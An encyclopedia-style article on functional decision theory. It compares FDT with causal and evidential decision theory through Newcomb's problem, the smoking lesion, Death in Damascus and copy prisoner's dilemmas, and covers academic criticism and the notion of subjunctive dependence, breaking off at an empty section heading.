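# Functional decision theory: logical dependence, counterfactuals and proposed repairs

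## Background: choices, predictors and two standard decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function her reasoning computes, everywhere that function is computed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed it as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which philosophers have debated since the late 1970s. In most everyday choices the three theories recommend the same act, because whatever varies with the agent's act does so only because the act causes it. Their recommendations can differ when something correlates with the act for another reason. In the best-known cases, the correlation comes from a predictor, meaning someone or something that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice.

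### Expected utility

All three theories score each option by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, since she would have had more fun. Failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not.

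- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

Studying has the higher score, so she should study, even though her table shows a better result for not studying whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world, as not studying does here. Dominance doesn't justify skipping study in this case, because studying changes her chance of passing. The probabilities in the sum must therefore be the probabilities of each outcome *if she takes the option*, and EDT, CDT and FDT disagree mainly about what that "if" means.

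### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

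| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The literature usually treats the dollar amounts as utilities.

Some people find it obvious that the agent should take one box, since almost everyone who does so leaves with a million and almost everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Others find it just as obvious that she should take both, since the money is already in the box or it is not. Suppose a friend who wants the agent to do well can see inside the opaque box. Whether the friend sees a million or nothing, he would advise her to take both boxes, so she may as well do that without hearing from him. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that philosophers have debated the case for over fifty years with no consensus in sight.

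### Evidential decision theory: conditioning on the act

EDT evaluates an act by what the agent should expect if she learned that she had done it. It uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome *o* given an act *a*, P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*). The agent ignores the cases in which she does not do *a* and asks how often *o* occurs in the rest.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent would be 99% confident that the opaque box was full if she learned that she had taken only that box, and 99% confident that it was empty if she learned that she had taken both.

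- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

The formula divides by P(*a*), so it leaves the value of an act undefined if the agent is certain she will not do it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a defect. An agent who is certain that she will pick up a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill cannot use conditioning to evaluate taking the $100. The usual defence is that nobody should be that certain of her own acts.

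### Causal graphs, interventions and causal decision theory

CDT evaluates an act by what it would cause. Many decision theorists make this precise with a causal graph, in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly causes the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes an example from Richard Jeffrey. When air pressure falls below a certain level, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The graph has three nodes, with arrows from pressure to barometer and from pressure to storm, but none between barometer and storm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure falls below that level on 20% of days, that the mercury drops on exactly those days, and that a storm follows on 90% of them but on only 5% of other days. Someone who sees that the mercury has dropped should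 expect a storm with probability 0.9. If she instead forces the mercury down by hand, she learns nothing about the weather, so she should use the overall probability of a storm, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the do-operator to mark this difference. The expression do(barometer = low) stands for an intervention. To compute its effects, one deletes the rule that normally fixes the variable, which removes every arrow pointing into it, and sets the variable to the chosen value. One then recomputes the variables downstream, those reachable by following arrows forward, and leaves the rest unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If a cook turns the gas to high but someone then sets the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare, while the gas knob stays on high.

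With this operator, CDT's formula is EDT's with P(*o* | do(*a*)) in place of P(*o* | *a*). Some other formulations are older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. The formulations lead to the same choice when a case meets their background assumptions.

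The causal graph for Newcomb's problem contains the barometer pattern. The agent's disposition causes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from her disposition to the act but doesn't change what is in the box. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the opaque box being full.

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
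- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of *p*, so an agent who follows CDT takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so the agent will usually leave with $1,000.

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but deny that this refutes their theory. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket does not make anyone rich. On their view, a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 was lucky to have such good options and chose the worse one, since taking both boxes would have given her $1,001,000. Some add that it would be rational for someone who expects to face the problem to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are there.

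### The smoking lesion

A second case, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, seems to count against EDT. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and, separately, gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. An agent who cannot observe whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

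Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then the calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing and survival in place of the full box. Conditioning on the act gives an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so EDT favours refraining. Intervening to make the agent smoke adds $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer, so CDT favours smoking. Most people side with CDT here. An agent who refrains gives up a pleasure to avoid a bad sign, but refraining doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

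It is doubtful how much the case proves against EDT. Defenders of EDT offer the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle"). Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. Ellery Eells, who developed the argument, also applied it to Newcomb's problem, where it leads to two-boxing. Critics reply that some agents do not know their own desires, or how those desires produce their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so the correlation that worries the agent could not exist. They call the problem "badly confused", advise philosophers to drop it, and base their objection to EDT on other cases.

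Yudkowsky and Soares say they discuss the smoking lesion problem only because of its historical significance. Gibbard and Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and also smoke. In both problems, a background process that her act does not affect settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky had argued in 2010 that the two problems are only partly alike. An agent who follows CDT will accept a binding commitment to one-box if she is offered it before the predictor has made a forecast, because it raises her chance of finding a million. She will refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, even before any cancer develops, because it does nothing for her health. A causal decision theorist can grant all this and still hold that the commitment to one-box is worth making only before the forecast is made.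 But the two problems differ in some way that the causal graph at the moment of choice leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the fact that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

### Functions, algorithms and physical processes

Describing what an agent and a good model of her have in common requires distinguishing between functions, algorithms and physical processes. A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition, for example, pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. An *algorithm* is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function can have many. A person might add the two numbers column by column from the right, or start at 6288 and count up 1,048 times. A *physical process* is what happens in the world when a machine or a brain carries out an algorithm, such as current moving through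 a pocket calculator or a child working out the sum with a pencil.

Two calculators may run different algorithms on different hardware and still compute the same function. A calculator with a damaged circuit might display 3159 for the sum above, but 6288 + 1048 would still be 7336. Supposing that a particular machine had displayed another number only requires supposing an ordinary malfunction. FDT requires suppositions like the function itself returning another number, which is arithmetically false.

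An agent's *decision function* assigns a choice to each decision problem she might face, where the problem includes her beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky and Soares use "function", "algorithm" and "procedure" interchangeably for this. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also represents decision algorithms as functions, but mentions in a footnote that a finer notion, on which different algorithms can have the same inputs and outputs, may suit some purposes. The choice of notion matters because a predictor may reach the agent's answer by very different steps from hers. Whether the two then count as computing "the same thing" depends on whether one compares their answers or their steps.

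### From timeless to functional decision theory

FDT grew out of work that began outside academic philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed timeless decision theory and wrote it up at length in 2010. An agent who follows this theory treats her choice as determining the output of an abstract computation, which her brain and a predictor's model of her may both carry out. Wei Dai published updateless decision theory in 2009, building on a suggestion by Vladimir Nesov. An agent who follows Dai's theory compares policies, which are plans that assign an act to every observation she might make, and picks the one that is best according to the beliefs she held before observing anything.

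According to Kocurek, the original motive for FDT was to find a decision theory for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code in a way that people do not. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares presented the theory to philosophers in 2017 as a third reading of the "if" in expected utility, alongside those of EDT and CDT. They named work by Dai, Yudkowsky and the philosophers David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn among its forerunners. Their formula keeps CDT's do-operator but applies it to a node for the output of the agent's decision function instead of a node for her physical act. The formula compares single acts, though they note that their preferred version, like Dai's theory, compares whole policies.

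## How functional decision theory chooses

FDT uses the same kind of intervention as CDT but applies it to the output of the agent's decision function instead of to her act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define the recommended act with an equation that, in slightly adapted notation, reads:

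FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* in *A* that maximises E[*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*)]

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world.
- *G* is a graph of which variables depend on which. Some of its nodes stand for the results of computations, such as the value of 6288 + 1048, and its arrows represent logical as well as causal dependence.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
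- *A* is the set of acts open to her, and *a* is one of them.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)", in quotation marks, is the name of a node in the agent's model. It stands for whatever her decision function returns when its inputs are *P*, *G* and *x*. Without the quotation marks, the same expression refers to the act that the calculation recommends.

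The node's name refers to the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless. The agent can have a node for the output without yet knowing the output, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

To use the formula, the agent goes through these steps:

1. She finds the node for her decision function's output on the problem she faces.
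2. She picks an available act, sets the node to that act, and removes any arrows pointing into the node.
3. She recomputes everything downstream. This includes her own act and anything else that depends on the same function, such as a prediction. She leaves the rest of the model alone.
4. She calculates the expected utility of the result.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other act, then performs the act with the highest score.

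In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function node to the agent's act and to the prediction, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box. If the agent sets the node to "one box", the box is full with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to "both boxes", the box is full with probability 0.01, and her expected payoff is $11,000, so she takes one box.

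EDT produces the same two figures by treating the act as evidence, whatever the source of the correlation, whereas FDT counts a correlation only if it runs through arrows that lead out of the function node. In the smoking lesion problem, the graph has an arrow from that node to the act but none to the lesion or the cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" therefore adds the pleasure of smoking without changing the chance of cancer, so an FDT agent smokes.

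To evaluate taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the agent supposes that her decision function returned "both boxes". In that imagined case, the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. If she foresees that she will take one box, she should be 99% confident that the opaque box is full, but this doesn't give her a reason to change her mind and take the other $1,000 as well, because she doesn't consider a case in which her act changes while her function's output stays the same. She doesn't have to believe that her choice sends a signal back in time to the prediction, but she does have to suppose something mathematically false, since her function actually returns "one box".

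### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose one player is the agent and the other is an exact copy of her, who has the same information and reasons in the same way. Each player cares only about her own payoff. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
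|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent who follows CDT notes that her choice has no effect on her copy's. If *q* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1. Defecting is better for every value of *q*. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

In FDT's graph, a single function node has arrows to both players' acts. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which gives the agent 3. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which gives her 1, so she cooperates. An agent who follows EDT also cooperates, because her cooperation would be good evidence of her copy's. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the box.

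FDT can recommend cooperation even when the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player would match the agent's output with probability *m*, whichever output she sets. Cooperating is then worth 3*m*, and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*, so she should cooperate if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The difficulty is justifying a value for *m*. Soares and Levinstein say that the outputs of similar algorithms should vary together, but concede that FDT still lacks a worked-out theory of similarity between algorithms.

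### Death in Damascus

CDT gives a definite answer in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some other problems with predictors, its answer changes as the agent thinks about it. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death predicted her choice yesterday and must now go to the city he predicted. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. She knows all this, and that he is a perfect predictor. In Soares and Levinstein's version, she values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1.

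Her choice does not cause Death to go anywhere, so under CDT she evaluates both options using the same probability that he will be in Damascus. But that probability depends on what she expects herself to do. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus.

- Staying: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100
- Fleeing: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks much better. Since she thinks of herself as someone who chooses the better option, she should become more confident that she will flee. That makes her more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better again.

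James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, proposed in 2012 that she should keep adjusting her beliefs until the calculation gives her no reason to change them. If *s* is her confidence that she will stay, staying is worth (1 − *s*) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth *s* × $1,000 − $1. The two are equal when *s* = 0.5005. Joyce permits her to do either at that point, while Frank Arntzenius, another causal decision theorist, thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that she picks at random with those probabilities, using a mental coin that Death can predict. She then dies every time, and almost half the time she also pays $1 to flee.

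Under FDT, both her act and Death's destination depend on the function node. If she sets it to "stay", Death comes to Damascus and she dies, which is worth $0. If she sets it to "flee", Death goes to Aleppo and she dies there, which is worth −$1. She therefore stays. Neither calculation uses her expectations about her own choice, so the answer doesn't change once she has worked it out.

In a variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free, and the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose outcome even Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of survival. Under FDT, this is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and choosing a city herself is worth $0, so she buys the coin. Under CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so at least one city always looks worth $500 or more. She therefore declines the coin, although she knows she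 will die without it.

Soares and Levinstein find this verdict hard to accept, but they allow that another version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case that they think no standard version can handle. The agent may go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or climb Mount Olympus at a cost of $1,001. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501, so dying there is worth a net $500. Surviving there is worth −$1. For any fixed location of Death, she does better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT rules the mountain out. Under FDT, the mountain is worth $500 and each city is worth nothing, because Death will be wherever she goes.

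These cases persuade only people who share the intuition that CDT gets them wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would not agree that it does, and that he knows of no case in which CDT, "properly spelled out", gives a problematic answer.

### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

The observation *x* is part of the function node's name. A CDT or EDT agent responds to an observation by revising her probabilities, whereas under the FDT formula she responds by changing which node she intervenes on. Her function has a separate output node for each possible observation, and she can set only the node that matches what she has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a policy version of the formula, which appears only in their footnotes. As far as they can tell, the difference between the two versions matters only in problems with several agents.

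*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a problem of this kind. Two copies of a deterministic agent play a prisoner's dilemma. They are randomly assigned the roles of guard and inmate, and each learns its role before choosing. The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
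| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

An agent who learns that she is the guard intervenes on the node for her function's output given the observation "guard", but the inmate's act depends on the node for "inmate". A function can return different acts for the two roles without contradiction, so neither node lies downstream of the other. The guard therefore treats the inmate's choice as fixed. Defecting gives her 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects, so she defects. The inmate reasons in the same way, so the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1, when they could have had 4 and 3 by both cooperating.

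Adding a deeper computation on which both nodes depend doesn't help. Intervening on the "guard" node removes the arrows pointing into it, so the intervention can't affect the "inmate" node through the deeper computation.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticise CDT for advising its followers to stop using it before they meet a predictor. An agent who expected the guard-inmate game would likewise want to stop using the act-by-act version of FDT. The policy version avoids the problem by putting a node for the whole policy upstream of both acts. With an equal chance of each role, the agent's expected payoffs before she learns her role are:

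- Cooperate in both roles: (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5
- Defect in both roles: (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5
- Cooperate only as guard: (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5
- Cooperate only as inmate: (−5 + 6) / 2 = 0.5

She chooses to cooperate in both roles, then cooperates in whichever one she gets. She is *updateless* because she chooses by the beliefs she held before her observation. The essay's author accepted this repair after a reader pointed to one of the footnotes, and limited the objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's printed formula. Wei Dai had earlier switched from choosing acts to choosing policies to fix a very similar problem in his updateless decision theory.

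Comparing policies takes more work than comparing acts. An agent with two possible acts and ten possible observations has 1,024 policies to compare, but only two acts to compare after any observation.

### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for FDT, but say that the others get their force from one about results. It has three premises:

1. One decision theory is better than another if its followers obtain more utility in fair problems.
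2. A problem is fair if the agent has accurate beliefs about it and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.
3. In fair problems, followers of FDT always do at least as well as followers of CDT and EDT, and sometimes do better.

It follows that FDT is the better theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by asking the reader to imagine a beloved daughter who is choosing a decision theory. Everyone can agree that it would be good news if she adopted the one that got her more of what she wanted. They think it would be strange if the correct theory were a different one, so that parents had reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, similarly thinks we should adopt whichever theory maximises utility most effectively, and he built a simulated environment in which FDT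 competes with its rivals. Such a simulation can show which agents do well, but not that doing well is the right test of a decision theory.

The evidence for the third premise is a list of cases. Those against CDT include Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares also use a problem they call XOR blackmail to argue against EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that she has no termites, so EDT tells her to pay, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

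If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they have no proof that none exists.

They also argue that such problems are common. Suppose ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each voter gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If all ten follow CDT and know that the others do too, nobody votes unless they already expect everyone else to. If all ten follow FDT, each knows that the others are reasoning the same way, so they all vote.

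#### Punishing a theory

Followers of FDT would do badly in a world where someone offered them only terrible options because they follow FDT, while offering followers of CDT excellent ones. Schwarz points out that it would be unwise to build an FDT agent for such a world. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can invent a problem like this for any theory, and they included the fairness condition to exclude such cases. A predictor who examined an agent's brain and penalised her for following CDT would be treating her unfairly. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the decision it expects, so anyone who predictably takes one box will probably get the million, however she reaches that decision.

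The fairness condition is hard to state precisely. Suppose a game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular follower of FDT. The outcome depends only on what the player does, so the game seems to meet the definition of fairness. Yet that follower of FDT always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares call the game unfair to her and say her result should be compared with that of a CDT follower who must act differently from a copy of herself to avoid punishment. They have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

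Schwarz also describes a case in which nobody sets out to punish anyone. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT in this situation. A reader replied that the problem is inconsistent if every father in the family faced the same choice and would certainly decide as his son does. Schwarz answered that he meant the connection between father and son to be only probable.

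#### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Causal decision theorists can reject the first premise if they think an agent can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally. Schwarz similarly distinguishes what an agent should choose from which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it scores well over its lifetime.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to act as if one had. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. CDT does badly by that standard because it advises agents to stop using it in future problems of this kind. Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept that consequence and say it can be rational to want to act one way beforehand and another way when the time comes. The appeal to precommitment is unlikely to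 persuade anyone who already accepts this.

Schwarz suggests that someone who wants agents with useful dispositions could change what the agents care about instead of adopting FDT. Suppose the player in the prisoner's dilemma above values her copy's payoff as much as her own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. If the copy defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. CDT therefore recommends cooperating, since it gives the higher total in both cases. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem almost never arise in the real world.

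#### Winning by one's own measure

The deepest disagreement is about how to measure success. Among everyone who faces Newcomb's predictor, people who take one box do far better on average than people who take both. But among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, those who take both get $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists think the second comparison is the relevant one, because the agent cannot affect what is in the box.

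Schwarz argues that the same dispute is hidden in the definition of fairness. The definition requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour, but the theories disagree about what counts as dependence. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, since the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent doesn't control. Schwarz allows that, on one reading, followers of FDT get more utility in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he considers that reading "tailored to FDT".

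Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning against CDT when causal decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one. They reply that every way of imagining alternative choices has its own notion of dominance. Each also has its own notion of success, unless there is an independent reason to compare averages across everyone who faces a problem. Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on such averages than selfish followers of CDT. He thinks a better test would be to take a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, and ask which theory gives better results once the agent is in them. He expects CDT to win by that test, but admits he cannot prove that the test is the right one.

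### Reception among academic decision theorists

Academic decision theorists have mostly been unconvinced. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear in places, made mistakes about CDT and EDT, and overlooked close relatives of FDT such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. He blamed the rejection mainly on the presentation and said it had nothing to do with the authors being outsiders.

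Will MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to help explain the gap between academic decision theorists and the online "rationality community", where FDT is popular. His assessment was largely negative, though he asked readers to take it as a sign of respect. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) includes comments from an anonymous reader who liked *Cheating Death in Damascus* but guessed that game theorists would reach the right answers with their usual methods once the problems were fully specified. The *Journal of Philosophy* later published a version of the paper.

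In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog counted one academic adherent of functional decision theory (FDT), then lowered the count to zero on learning that Levinstein does not accept it. The count was his impression and was not based on a survey. In a reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a writer who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist asks to be included. The writer concedes that FDT may be underdefined, but thinks that well-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do.

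## Subjunctive dependence: when one computation's output bears on another's

To apply FDT, an agent must know what else would differ if her decision function returned a different act. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. More loosely, the outputs of two processes are subjunctively dependent if they would vary together because the processes compute the same or logically related functions.

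Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist apart from the systems that compute them. They describe two systems as depending on a shared function, rather than on each other, only to keep the exposition simple.

### Shared computation, causation and coincidence

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees the Paris calculator show 7336 can be fairly sure that the Tokyo calculator will too, although no signal passes between them. She can't be certain, because she may have misread the display or a cosmic ray may have struck one of the circuits.

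Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators' outputs can match without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events, but two on opposite sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently.

Two further details in the example distinguish this relation from others: a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator there displays, and both calculators happen to be pink. The table shows what would differ under two suppositions.

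| | If a fault made the Paris calculator show 3159 | If 6288 + 1048 were 3159 |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe's note | 3159 | 3159 |
| Tokyo calculator's display | 7336 | 3159 |
| Tokyo calculator's colour | Pink | Pink |

The scribe's note depends causally on the Paris display, so it changes whenever the display does. The Tokyo display depends on the sum but not on what happens in Paris. Both calculators are pink by coincidence, so if the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

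Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, since the scribe would write something different if the calculator displayed something different. This fits their stated definition less well than it fits the loose idea of things that would vary together, because the scribe copies a number without adding anything up. Including causal dependence means that an agent who follows FDT counts the ordinary effects of her act as well as any copies or predictions of it. The order of events doesn't matter, and Soares and Levinstein point out that a prediction can depend on the agent's decision function even if the predictor made it before she was born.

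### Two predictors with the same record

The difference between shared computation and mere correlation can change what FDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose two predictors are each right about 99% of people. The first builds a model of the agent's reasoning and runs it. The second, an example from Bentham's Bulldog, checks whether the agent has a certain gene. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all people have the gene, 99% of those with it take both boxes, and 99% of those without it take one. The second predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who lack the gene.

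The first predictor is like the one in the standard problem, so FDT's earlier calculation applies unchanged.

In the second case, her function's output has no bearing on her genes. If she doesn't know whether she has the gene, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 whichever output she chooses.

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

| | Predictor models her reasoning | Predictor reads her gene |
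|---|---|---|
| FDT, one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| FDT, both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| EDT, one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| EDT, both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

An FDT agent therefore takes one box in the first case and both boxes in the second. An EDT agent takes one box in each case, because her choice is equally good evidence about the prediction.

If a predictor sequenced the agent's genome and worked out from it how she would reason about the boxes, he would be modelling her reasoning too, so the use of biological data isn't what makes the second predictor different. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the model to be a mental picture, a computer simulation or a set of notes on scratch paper.

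If followers of FDT all knew how the gene reader worked, they would all take both boxes, and he would be right only about the half who have the gene. His 99% record must therefore come mostly from people who choose in some other way or whose genes interfere with their choices. Soares and Levinstein similarly point out that a brain lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for fixed inputs. It can only change something else, such as which algorithm the agent uses.

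#### Predictors who always agree

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is implausible to treat a simulation and a gene reader differently if they always make the same predictions. He imagines a simulation that errs about exactly those people whose choices don't match their genes, so it agrees with the gene reader about everyone. He takes FDT to recommend taking one box when the simulation makes the prediction and both boxes when the gene reader does. But suppose both predictors send a signal, and the first to arrive determines what goes in the box. He argues that since the signals are the same, it can't matter which arrives first.

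Two readers on LessWrong answered that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. If a woman has the gene but takes one box, the gene reader predicted that she would take both, and by stipulation so did the simulation. The simulation's output matches her gene even when her reasoning leads her to a different choice, so she has no reason to think that the output depends on her decision function.

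This reply works if the two predictors would agree whatever her function returned. If they agree only by luck, FDT does distinguish between them, because a different output from her function would have changed a faithful simulation but not the gene. She would then care which signal arrived first, which Bentham's Bulldog would still find absurd. But such luck would be very unlikely. If two predictors are each right 99% of the time and err independently, they disagree about roughly 2% of people, and the chance that they would agree about a thousand people in a row is about two in a billion.

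### A dilemma about similar algorithms

Many predictors take account of the agent's reasoning without running an exact copy of it. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a change in his own algorithm would also change that of his brother or of a near-exact copy of him. Suppose his algorithm in fact returns "one box". FDT then requires him to say whether a predictor's somewhat different algorithm would have returned "both boxes" if his had.

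He sees two ways to answer, and thinks that both fail:

- The dependence is just conditional credence, meaning how confident the agent would be about the other algorithm's output if she learned her own. FDT then becomes a form of EDT.
- The dependence is something else. In that case, functional decision theorists must say what it is, and he thinks they have no plausible account.

#### Conditional credence

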